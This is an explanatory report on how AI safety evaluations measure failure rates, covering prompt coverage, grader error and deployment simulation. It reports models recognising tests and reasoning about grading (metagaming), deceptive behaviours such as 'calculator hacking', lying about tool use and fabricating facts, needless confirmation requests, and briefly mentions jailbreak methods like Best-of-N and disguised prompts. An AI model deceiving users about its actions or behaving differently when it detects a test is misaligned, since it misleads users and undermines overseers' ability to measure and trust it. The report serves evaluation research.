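# Prompt coverage and automated grader reliability in AI safety evaluations

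## What does a safety evaluation measure, and how can it be wrong?

A safety evaluation tests whether, or how often, an AI model does something that its developer or a regulator doesn't want it to do. The evaluator gives the model a set of prompts, collects the responses, grades each one as acceptable or not, and reports the share that failed. Developers run these tests before they release a model and publish the results in system cards, which accompany the release. A test can produce thousands of responses, so a program usually grades them. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government institutes that measure advanced AI, defines automated evaluations as those in which a program, often a large language model (LLM), grades the responses.

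The reported percentage depends on the model, which prompts the evaluator chose, how many there were, and how well the responses were graded.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A hypothetical pharmacy chain wants to put a chat assistant on its website to answer questions about medicines. Its policy requires any answer that names a dose to also tell the customer to check it with a pharmacist. The assistant is the *target model*, the model being tested for safety. A *failure* is a response that breaks the policy, in this case by naming a dose without that advice.

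A measured failure rate depends on how the evaluator defines failure. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of three AI scribes (programs that write up medical consultations), the share of notes flagged as faulty rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which studies attempts to trick models into producing harmful text, had human labellers count a response as harmful if it showed intent to comply, even if its instructions would not have worked. An evaluator who required working instructions would get a lower rate from the same responses. The term "true failure rate" therefore assumes a fixed definition, applied consistently.

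An evaluation's prompts can differ from the *deployment distribution*, which is the mix of conversations and tasks that the model receives in real use, each weighted by how often it occurs. Suppose that 20% of customers' questions concern children and 80% concern adults, but the evaluator worries more about children and writes 400 prompts about them and 600 about adults. *Coverage* is the extent to which a prompt set includes the kinds of situation in which the model could fail. This set covers both age groups, but if some customers write in Polish and none of the prompts are in Polish, it doesn't cover those customers' questions. *Representativeness* is the extent to which situations appear in the prompt set in the same proportions as in real use. This set is unrepresentative because 40% of its prompts concern children, twice the real share.

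People often call a sample "representative" if it includes at least one of every kind, or if it is a miniature with the same proportions as the population. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) calls the first kind of sample Noah's Ark and the second a model train set. A sample can easily be one and not the other. For example, a thousand customer questions drawn at random would have roughly the right proportions, but would probably include nothing about a drug that comes up once in 5,000 questions.

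Suppose the assistant fails on 16% of questions about children and 6% of questions about adults. The 1,000 prompts then yield 64 + 36 = 100 failures. *Prevalence* is the share of responses in a stated population that are failures. The population has to be stated because prevalence is 10% among the evaluation responses but 8% in real use (0.2 × 16% + 0.8 × 6%).

Last comes the marking. An *automated grader* (also "LLM judge" or "autograder") is a program, usually a language model with a written rubric, that marks each response as a failure or not. Suppose it does this:

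| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 62 | 38 | 100 |
| Acceptable responses | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| All responses | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

The evaluator reports a failure rate of 8%. The grader flags 62% of real failures, and this share is its *sensitivity*, or recall. It wrongly flags 18 of the 900 acceptable responses, which gives a *false positive rate* of 2%. Its *specificity* is one minus the false positive rate, or 98%. *Youden's J* is sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is 0.60 here. A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that flags acceptable responses and real failures at the same rate has a J of 0, and its verdicts carry no information.

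*Precision* is the share of flagged responses that are real failures, here 62 of 80, or 77.5%. Unlike sensitivity and the false positive rate, it changes with prevalence even when the grader behaves the same way. If only 100 of 100,000 responses were failures, this grader would flag 62 of them along with 1,998 acceptable responses, and its precision would fall to 3%.

A real evaluator cannot fill in the table, because a pharmacist would have to read all 1,000 responses. The evaluator can instead have the pharmacist read a sample of, say, 200. Responses with both a human label and a grader's verdict form a *calibration set*, which the evaluator uses to estimate the grader's error rates. A random sample of 200 would contain about 20 failures, so the estimate of sensitivity would be based on only those responses.

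Papers differ in what they call a "positive". In the definitions above it is a failure, as in medicine, where a positive test means disease. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also follows this convention, counting a successful attack as a positive. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use "positive" for a correct answer, so their sensitivity is specificity as defined above, and vice versa.

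### From keyword lists to rubrics

The crudest way to grade is keyword matching. A script searches each response for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help with that" and counts a reply to a harmful request as a failure if it finds none. This takes little computation, but it misgrades responses when a model declines in words that nobody listed, or apologises and then complies. *Writerslogic at PAN 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry that still used this method, with more than 100 patterns in 22 languages. It labelled a response safe if a pattern matched or if the request was harmless. The entry came third, with an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of 0.66. A trained classifier that the same team tried scored 0.834 on validation data but 0.448 on the competition's test data.

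Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples, so they can recognise abuse in wording that nobody anticipated. *A Coin Flip for Safety* places them in the early period of safety evaluation, alongside datasets such as RealToxicityPrompts (2020). But they need new labelled examples for each new kind of failure. A language model grading with a rubric needs only a new paragraph of instructions, and from 2023 such graders became the usual choice. In the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour with a grader prompt for each, all run on the company's GPT-5 Thinking model.

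One type of automated grader has not cleanly replaced another. Llama Guard (2023) is a language model fine-tuned as a safety classifier. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, first used a panel of judge models, then switched to a single evaluator that MLCommons trained (Messing, 2026, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*).

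### Can it fail, and how often will it?

Evaluators want to know whether anything can make a model fail and how often it will fail once people are using it. Williams and colleagues call these "two intertwined goals" of current evaluations. Those evaluations consist largely of prompts selected for being difficult, severe or adversarial.

Such prompts are the right tool for the first question, because a single genuine failure answers it and ordinary conversations might never produce one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examines an attack called Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to a prompt and tries again, up to 10,000 times. Standard practice counts the attack as a success if the grader flags any of the responses. If a model fails on one attempt in 1,000, then 10,000 attempts will almost certainly include a failure, and the evaluator will report a success rate of 100%. A model that fails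 on every attempt gets the same score. The success rate therefore answers the first question but can't be used to work out the answer to the second.

Milder selection causes the same trouble. OpenAI's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, real user prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. Williams and colleagues set these beside the rates later found in ChatGPT traffic. Some of the figures for GPT-5.4 Thinking, with the ratio worked out from them:

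| Category | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Failures per 100,000 responses in use | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

Both columns come from graders and include any errors the graders made. Even so, no single conversion factor turns one column into the other, and the five categories rank differently in each. Sexual content is the most common category in use but a distant third on the hard prompts.

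As a baseline, Williams and colleagues learned a separate conversion for each category from past releases, fitting a line on logarithmic scales through the results for three earlier models. For seven of nine categories, the estimate for GPT-5.4 was within a factor of about two of the observed rate. For extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, the two categories where the hard prompts had produced no failures, the estimate was less than a tenth of the observed rate. The method also works only if someone has already measured the earlier models' failure rates in use.

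This is because a failure rate over a prompt set is a weighted average, and whoever built the set chose the weights. The pharmacy can correct its average because it knows the failure rate for each age group and how often each group occurs in use. The same correction isn't possible for a set of prompts that somebody picked because they had caused failures, since the set leaves out most ordinary situations and nobody knows how much real traffic each prompt represents.

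Hard prompts are still needed. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a post on the same research, says traditional evaluations are better for rare, severe failures.

### Three sources of error in one number

If the aim is to estimate how often a model will fail in use, the error in a reported rate splits into three parts:

> reported rate − true deployment rate = chance error + grader bias on the evaluation prompts + (true failure rate on the evaluation prompts − true deployment rate)

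*Chance error* is the gap between the reported rate and the rate the same grader would report on an unlimited supply of prompts of the same kind. *Grader bias* is the gap between that unlimited-supply rate and the true failure rate on those prompts. The last part is the gap between the true failure rate on those prompts and the true failure rate in real use. The equation holds because the intermediate rates cancel when the parts are added.

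Survey research standardly divides errors into errors of measurement, where the answer on the form differs from the truth, and errors of representation, where the people in the sample differ from the population. *TED-On* (2019) describes this division and adapts it to data from online platforms. In a safety evaluation, a grader's mistakes are errors of measurement, and unrepresentative or too few prompts lead to errors of representation.

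For the pharmacy, grader bias is false alarms minus misses. False alarms add 2% of the 90% of responses that are acceptable, or 1.8 percentage points. Misses take away 38% of the 10% that are failures, or 3.8 points. The bias is −2 points. The prompts, with their surplus of children, fail 2 points more often than real questions do. Leave chance aside, and:

> 8% − 8% = 0 − 2 + 2

The evaluator reports a failure rate of 8%, which matches the true rate in use, even though the grader misses more than a third of failures and the evaluation uses the wrong mix of prompts. Comparing the report with real use would not reveal either problem.

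This agreement can break when either the grader or the assistant improves. If the chain buys a perfect grader, the reported rate rises to 10% and the evaluation becomes less accurate. If the chain instead keeps the old grader and retrains the assistant to fail half as often on every kind of question, the true rate falls to 4% in use and 5% on the evaluation prompts. At 5%, the grader's false alarms and misses balance (1.9 points each), so it reports 5%, and the evaluation now overstates the true rate in use by a quarter. Restated in terms of failures, Lee and colleagues' general rule is that an imperfect grader that is better than chance overstates failure rates below some threshold and understates them above it. For the pharmacy's grader, the threshold is 5%. Statistical formulas can correct for this bias when the grader's error rates are known.

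In the retraining example, we assumed that the grader's sensitivity and false positive rate stayed the same for the new assistant, but they may change. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a grader's error rates can depend on the material it reads, so we can't generally assume that error rates measured on one AI agent apply to another. For this reason, the identity uses the grader's bias *on the evaluation prompts* rather than a general grader bias.

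Only chance error reliably shrinks as the evaluator adds more prompts of the same kind. With 1,000 prompts and a flagged rate of 8%, the standard error is about 0.9 points, so a repeat with fresh prompts would usually land between 6.3% and 9.7%. This calculation treats the prompts as a sample from a larger set of similar prompts. AI 800-3 (2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy across the wider set of similar questions.

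An ordinary confidence interval covers only chance error, not the other two parts. Messing had three judge models grade 141 responses to AILuminate prompts. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance in the estimated safety rate, and disagreement between judges about particular responses contributed a further 16.7%. Changing the judge changes the grader bias, and adding prompts does not remove the difference between judges' averages. In his simulations, intervals that did not account for such choices contained the right value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around a wrong estimate. Messing's method measures how much results vary with such choices. He treats whether the judge is correct and whether the prompts cover what they should as separate questions that need outside evidence.

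The third part of the identity can itself have two components. In a *deployment simulation*, an evaluator replays recorded conversations with an unreleased model to estimate how often it will fail in use. Each replay starts from a *conversation prefix*, which is the record up to and including one of the user's messages. If a pharmacy customer asked about opening hours and then about a child's dose of ibuprofen, the prefix ends with the ibuprofen question, and the new assistant writes the next reply. The prompts are real, but the replay may not reproduce the conditions of use. For instance, the live assistant might look up a drug database, while the replay gets an outdated copy or an error message. The model can then fail more or less often than it would on the same question in use. Williams and colleagues estimated this environment error by simulating a model already in service, using its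 own conversations, and comparing the result with its actual record. They found that the environment error can partly cancel the error from outdated prompts.

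## How closely do evaluation prompts resemble real use?

An evaluator can write prompts by hand, have a language model generate them, collect real prompts on which an earlier model failed, or draw real prompts at random. Only random draws produce a sample of real use, and even they miss some of it.

### Where the prompts come from

Hand-written prompts represent the situations their authors thought of. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open text datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 70 were hand-written, mostly by the researchers who published them.

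Writing prompts by hand lets an evaluator include situations that are rare in real traffic. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, used 1,250 English prompts that trained annotators wrote to cover four kinds of harm at four levels of severity. They sent each prompt to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 and found harmful content in 141 responses (11.3%). Hu and colleagues point out that this figure doesn't estimate how common harm is in real traffic.

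Of the 144 datasets, 26 consist of prompts made from templates, which turn a small number of hand-written prompts into many. One, HolisticBias, combines 26 sentence patterns with about 600 descriptions of people to make roughly 460,000 test cases. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Singapore's government technology agency applied attack templates to 1,600 prompts to make 33,600. The larger set tests many more phrasings of the same 1,600 requests.

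A model's overall unsafe-response rate can depend on how many disguised variants of each prompt the test includes. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 269 risks from an internal Chinese safety policy and wrote a question and a statement for each. They then applied 21 kinds of disguise, such as hiding the request in an acrostic. The resulting set had 538 plain queries and 8,877 disguised ones, none of them from user logs. Four models gave unsafe responses to between 0.93% and 3.35% of the plain queries and between 11.68% and 30.05% of the disguised ones. Because 94% of the queries were disguised, the overall rates were 11.06% to 28.43%. With equal numbers of plain and disguised queries, each model's overall rate would have been between half and two-thirds as high.

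A generated prompt set represents what one model writes when asked for, say, harmful requests. Of the 102 datasets that Röttger and colleagues found from 2023 onwards, 21 were entirely synthetic, usually generated by a variant of GPT-3.5. *SafetyFlow* (2025) describes an automated pipeline that produced 23,446 prompts averaging about 20 characters. Prompts are easy to generate this way, but Röttger and colleagues question whether they can reproduce the messiness and diversity of real conversations.

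Some prompt sets mix real and generated material. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that Mixtral and GPT-4 rewrote plain harmful requests for WildJailbreak, using two to seven tactics taken from real attempts to get around a model's safeguards. The tactics were picked at random, so the set doesn't show how often people use each one.

Collections of earlier failures, such as OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, include only failures that a person or grader detected. They leave out everything the earlier model handled well, so they are poor at finding new faults in a later model. For example, if a pharmacy's old assistant always answered questions about antibiotics correctly, the set would contain no antibiotic questions, and a new assistant that got them wrong could still pass.

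Sampling prompts at random from production traffic avoids this selection. Williams and colleagues sampled users' messages uniformly from recent ChatGPT traffic and analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. Because every message was equally likely to be chosen, a conversation with 40 user messages was 40 times as likely to be sampled on any given draw as a conversation with one. This weighting is right for estimating failures per response but wrong for estimating the share of conversations that contain a failure.

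Their sample still represents only part of OpenAI's traffic. It excludes ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, the coding tool Codex, temporary chats, and conversations with attached files, such as a photo of a prescription. It leaves out OpenAI's employees and users who don't let the company use their data to improve its models. Random samples are also likely to miss very rare situations, and they can't include uses that begin only after the model's release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reliance on outdated information as an example of a problem that may appear only in real use.

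Few public datasets resemble a random sample of real use. Röttger and colleagues found very few that consist of natural conversations with a model. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling (using whatever material is at hand). In 2024, 34 of 59 new safety datasets took some or all of their prompts from older ones, up from 10 of 43 the year before, so the number of datasets overstates how much new material they add.

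### Six dimensions of coverage

A prompt set can cover one aspect of use well and another not at all. The aspects that matter most for safety tests are the category of harm, the language and culture, the user's intent, the length of the conversation, the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), and the tools the model can use.

Two later reviews extend the counts in *SafetyPrompts*. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) coded 210 safety benchmarks. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) coded 40 benchmarks for agents, which are models that act through tools, such as by sending emails or running code.

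| Dimension | What the reviewers counted | Number | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Tests only risks defined in advance | 170 of 210 | Yu and colleagues |
| Language | English only | 113 of 144 | Röttger and colleagues |
| Conversation length | Isolated single exchanges | 143 of 210 | Yu and colleagues |
| Tool use | Runs in a sandbox, not a container or live system | 34 of 40 | Li and colleagues |
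| Tool use | Gives the agent a fixed, limited set of tools | 26 of 40 | Li and colleagues |

These counts depend on judgement. Yu and colleagues ask readers to treat their counts as indications of trends, and in Li and colleagues' review the first author initially assigned benchmarks to risks. The reviews also can't cover tests that developers keep private. When Röttger and colleagues looked at 29 leading model releases in mid-2024, 16 reported some quantitative safety results, and 11 of those 16 used undisclosed data.

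A prompt set that covers every category of harm can still be far from representative of real use. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on the MLCommons benchmark, lists 12 hazard categories, but real requests don't spread evenly over such categories. Yu and colleagues estimate that in WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, 5.9% of queries concern sexual content and 0.05% concern self-harm. A test with 100 prompts for each would give self-harm more than 100 times its weight in WildChat relative to sexual content. Evaluators may have good reason to do this, because self-harm failures can be fatal, but the overall average then doesn't describe any real population of requests.

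Counting the 113 English-only datasets understates the language gap. Ten others are only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French have one each. One multilingual set covers 106 languages, but its makers used machine translation from English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) argues that detecting unsafe content in Taiwanese Mandarin takes local cultural knowledge, which translated data doesn't supply. Translation also wouldn't produce the homophones and swapped characters that Chinese writers use to disguise a request.

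English-only tests probably make models look safer than they are. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites work by Shen and colleagues in which models gave unsafe responses much more often when a malicious prompt was in a language with little training data. It also cites a survey of nearly 300 publications, which found that the gap between languages in safety research was growing.

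*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) classes the user intent as malicious in all 520 prompts in AdvBench and all 400 in HarmBench, two of the best-known sets. *Intent Laundering* (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in both sets and found far more openly alarming language than its authors would expect from real attackers. People planning identity theft, for example, seldom type "commit identity theft". The word counts describe only the datasets, so checking the claim about attackers would take a sample of real attacks.

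Sets of malicious prompts also leave out users who mean no harm. Hu and colleagues found 40 responses that were more harmful than the prompts that led to them, and 32 of these followed prompts that annotators had rated safe. In these cases the model added unrequested harmful detail. A set of malicious prompts would have missed all 32, which made up 23% of the harmful responses in the study, though most were at the lowest level of severity and none was at the highest. Röttger and colleagues raise a related worry about vulnerable people, whose conversations look nothing like an attack.

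Test prompts are often short as well. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* reports that 400 direct requests from HarmBench average 18 tokens (words or pieces of words), with a maximum of 39. The harmful prompts from WildJailbreak average 142. Length matters because safeguards can weaken or shift as a conversation grows. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which refusal rates changed by 30–70% once the model's input passed 100,000 tokens. Replayed conversations can include many earlier messages, but Williams and colleagues generate only the next reply, so users cannot react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating further turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

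Many tests don't include a system prompt. Hu and colleagues sent every prompt without one and with content filters switched off. Goh and colleagues object that customers use a finished application. A filter may stop a harmful answer that the bare model would have given. But they also cite studies in which small changes to a system prompt, or documents retrieved from a database, made a model less safe. A test of the bare model can therefore overstate or understate the application's risk, and the evaluator can't tell which without testing the application.

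The files, emails and error messages an agent reads as it works are part of its prompt, and any of them may affect what it does next. Li and colleagues report that agents consistently behave unsafely more often in benchmarks with more realistic surroundings than in less realistic ones covering similar risks. The benchmarks also differ in their tasks and scoring, so realism may not fully explain the difference. In 13 of the 40 benchmarks they tallied, the pressure to misbehave comes from the agent's environment, such as a malicious instruction in a web page. Only 6 test for the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown.

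Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four agent benchmarks and compared the rankings. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement. W was 0.10, which they could not distinguish from chance. The four benchmarks cover three categories of risk, so perfect agreement was unlikely, but a developer that used only one of them could not assume that a model that ranked well on it would also rank well on the others.

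A prompt set can cover each dimension separately and still miss combinations of them. A pharmacy testing a chatbot could write prompts in Polish, prompts about overdoses and prompts that come late in long conversations, but none that asks about an overdose in Polish late in a long conversation. Twelve categories of harm, 10 languages and 3 conversation lengths make 360 combinations, before counting differences in intent, system prompts or tools. Few prompt sets can cover them all, so evaluators have to decide which combinations matter.

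### How a fixed list of harms limits an evaluation

Most safety tests start from a list of harms. For each harm, the evaluator writes prompts and gives the grader a rubric. These tests can miss a failure that isn't on the list because no prompt is designed to provoke it, and the grader has no rubric for counting it if it happens anyway.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant starts telling customers that it has reserved a medicine for them when it can't reserve anything. The chain's policy is about doses, so all of the test prompts ask about doses. Even if a reply to one of these prompts included the false claim, the grader would pass it as long as the reply told the customer to check the dose with a pharmacist.

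Even with randomly drawn prompts, an evaluation can miss misbehaviour that its grader doesn't check for. In ordinary conversations with users, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web, which Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking. A grader that checked only for known categories would not have counted this. Finding it required an audit that looked for new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues later ran such an audit on simulated conversations and concluded that it would have caught the behaviour before release. But this is one fairly common behaviour, found in retrospect, so the result is weak evidence of how well the audit would find others.

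Failures missing from the graders' list are not necessarily rare. After calculator hacking was added to the list, graders found it in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses. That rate was higher than the rates for 8 of the 11 kinds of disallowed or sensitive content that Williams and colleagues tracked, including self-harm and graphic violence.

Yu and colleagues sorted their 210 benchmarks by what was known about the risks. Of these, 170 test risks defined in advance, and 33 search for new examples of familiar risks, for instance by automatically altering prompts until one works. Another 5 test problems that machine-learning researchers have documented but safety evaluators seldom consider, and only 2 look for risks that nobody had anticipated. Only 72 of the 210 state which risks they leave out.

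A longer list of harms improves coverage less than it seems to. The *SafetyFlow* pipeline generated its own list of 265 subcategories, but its prompts still cover only the harms on that list. Broad categories can also hide differences between prompts. Yu and colleagues cite research in which prompts labelled "violent wrongdoing" fell into distinct groups, such as planning an attack and role-playing a story, so a test could include hundreds of prompts in that category but no role-play.

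Fixed lists are useful because an evaluator can't compare two models, or check a forecast, if the definition of failure changes in between. Williams and colleagues first run an open-ended audit and add whatever they find to the list. They then freeze the list and the graders before estimating any rates, which keeps the measurements comparable. However, the audit can find only what its automated reviewer flags as a problem.

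### Can models recognise a test?

Evaluation prompts can differ from real use in ways that a model can detect. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, the test will understate its failure rate in real use, even if the prompts cover every kind of request.

Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable tests are in three ways, using GPT-5.2 both to produce the responses and to judge them. First, a separate GPT-5.2 call with no memory of the task read the full record and classified it as real use or an evaluation. Second, they measured how often the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, explicitly mentioned being in an evaluation. Third, they used a monitor to detect *metagaming*, meaning reasoning about the oversight process, such as how the task will be graded.

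They compared real ChatGPT conversations, simulated ones, and six groups of traditional evaluations:

| Material | Samples | Classified as an evaluation | Mentions an evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 300,000 | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 224,000 | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 10,000 | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 1,000 | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
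| SWE-Bench (coding) | 3,000 | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 1,000 | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 360 | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 809 | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The sample sizes are for the first measure, and most are rounded. Sample sizes for the other measures differ slightly, except that the simulation had 300,000 samples for the second measure. The scheming tests check for deception and sabotage, and the reward-hacking tests check for cheating to get a better score.

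The detector classified 98.9–100% of the traditional evaluations as evaluations, about 18 times the rate for real conversations. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious format cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for evaluations seemed to be mostly ones in which people were informally testing ChatGPT or asking for help with schoolwork.

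The 26.8% average for the scheming tests comes mostly from one of their 15 datasets. That dataset, in which the model can sabotage a safety evaluation, supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 samples, and the model mentioned an evaluation in 43.7% of them. In 8 of the other 14 datasets, it never did. A different mix of datasets would have given a very different average.

A model can also recognise a test without behaving differently in it. On the AIME mathematics problems, the detector identified nearly every record as an evaluation, yet the model being tested rarely reasoned about oversight while solving them. The detector's results show that a model can identify these records as evaluations if it tries to, but the detector was instructed to try and could read the response as well as the prompt.

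Williams and colleagues used a monitor to score, from 0 to 100, how far metagaming had influenced the model's decisions. The average score was 50.5 for the scheming tests, 72.7 for the reward-hacking tests and 0.08 for real use. But the monitor inferred this influence from the model's reasoning and actions. To measure the effect directly, an evaluator would have to give a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test and compare the failure rates. The table doesn't allow that comparison because its rows contain different tasks.

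Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a model could adopt a single strategy once it detects a test. A thousand more prompts of the same kind would then mostly measure that strategy again and reveal little about how the model behaves outside tests.

The detector labeled real and simulated conversations as evaluations about equally often. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that a model can't tell the two apart. The detector was choosing only between real use and an evaluation, and it might still be able to spot a replay if asked to look for one.

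The detector and the monitors are also automated graders. This is less of a problem than usual for the detector, because Williams and colleagues knew where each record came from and could count its mistakes. They had no independent way to check what the model was thinking, so they couldn't do the same for the monitors. The 0.018% and 0.007% in the table correspond to roughly 54 and 21 flagged responses, so a monitor that wrongly flagged one response in 20,000 would account for about 15 of the flags in each case. The model may also recognise a test without writing that down, so an unflagged chain of thought doesn't show that it was unaware.

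## Can replayed conversations predict failures after release?

Replaying old conversations with a new model can forecast large changes in failure rates fairly well, but some forecasts have been badly wrong. Most of the evidence comes from Williams and colleagues, who tested this method, called deployment simulation, on the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

### The five steps

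Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to replace its assistant with a newer model. A deployment simulation would go like this:

1. The chain draws customers' messages at random from recent conversations with the old assistant. For each message, it keeps the conversation prefix and deletes everything after it.
2. The new assistant writes the next response to each prefix, in a setup as close as possible to the live website.
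3. An automated auditor reads the responses and looks for kinds of failure that aren't on the chain's list.
4. The chain adds any that matter to the list, freezes a grader prompt for each kind of failure, and records the share of responses that each grader flags. These shares are its forecasts.
5. After release, the chain runs the same graders on real conversations with the new assistant and compares the results with the forecasts.

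Williams and colleagues write X → Y for model X answering prefixes from model Y's conversations. For example, GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2 means GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's traffic. For a category of failure c, r_c(X → Y) is the share of replayed responses that fail in that way, and r_c(X) is the share that do so once X is in use. The forecast is that r_c(X) will equal r_c(X → Y).

The failure rates in replayed conversations and after release won't be exactly equal, even if everything goes well. When a replay starts in the middle of a conversation, the new assistant has to continue from the old assistant's replies, whereas after release it will continue from its own.

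The method is attractive because nobody has to think up the situations in which a model might fail. Williams and colleagues argue that random sampling reduces the coverage problem to simulating enough responses and making the audit sensitive enough to detect problems in them. An evaluator can then widen coverage by spending more on computing, without writing more tests.

They tracked 20 categories of failure. Eleven concern what the model says to users, such as harassment, extremism, help with violent crime, or encouraging unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished work it hasn't done. Each grader marked only the last response in a conversation.

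Of the roughly 1.3 million conversations, about 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, from two weeks in March 2026, and about 200,000 were with each of the three earlier models. The sample left out business, API and coding traffic, so the forecasts and the checks on them apply to ordinary consumer chat. Williams and colleagues fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the outcomes, but ran the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 simulations retrospectively.

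### Will a failure become more or less common?

The easiest thing to forecast is the direction of change. Williams and colleagues compared the simulated rate for each new model with the simulated rate for the model before it. As a rival forecast, they compared the two models' failure rates on Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That set covers nine of the 20 categories, so three changes of model give 27 cases:

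| Actual change in the failure rate | Cases | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

The simulation outperformed Challenging Prompts only on large changes. Both methods did little better than chance at predicting the direction of small changes, but those errors hardly matter. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, for example, the self-harm rate only fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 responses. Across all 20 categories, including those that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of large changes.

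Extremism accounts for three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong. None of the four models failed on any of its extremism prompts, so each comparison was a tie, and Williams and colleagues counted ties as wrong. Without extremism, simulation got 9 of 10 large changes right and Challenging Prompts got 7. The simulation's success on extremism may be partly luck. It forecast a rise from 0.7 to 1.3 per 100,000 for GPT-5.1, which, with about 200,000 prefixes for each model, means going from about one flagged response to about two.

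A more practical problem with the 12 out of 13 is that it counts only cases in which the rate turned out to change a lot, and a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet know which cases those are. The developer does know how large a change the simulation forecasts. Based on the rounded rates that Williams and colleagues published, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 of the 27 cases, and it got the direction right in 10 of those 12. Both errors were about GPT-5.2. For instance, the simulation forecast that the rate of violent wrongdoing would fall by more than half, but it rose by a quarter. Another wrong forecast, of a slightly smaller change, fell just below the 1.5 cutoff.

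So a large forecast change is a fairly good sign that the actual change will be in the same direction. But ten out of 12 comes from a small sample, and the categories within one release aren't independent.

### How close were the forecast rates?

Williams and colleagues measure the error in a forecast rate by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both wrong by a factor of 2. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 across all the forecasts, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

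The forecasts also correlate strongly with the actual rates. Across 60 forecasts (20 categories for each of three models), the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

A high correlation is easy to get here because some categories are more than 100 times as common as others. Any method that roughly separates common failures from rare ones will achieve it, including assuming that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

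The two methods differ in which categories they get wrong. These are some of the rates per 100,000 responses:

| Failure | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
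| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools is the best evidence that the method works. The rate more than tripled from GPT-5.2 to the next model, and the forecast was within 5% of the new rate. GPT-5.2's record alone gave no sign of the increase.

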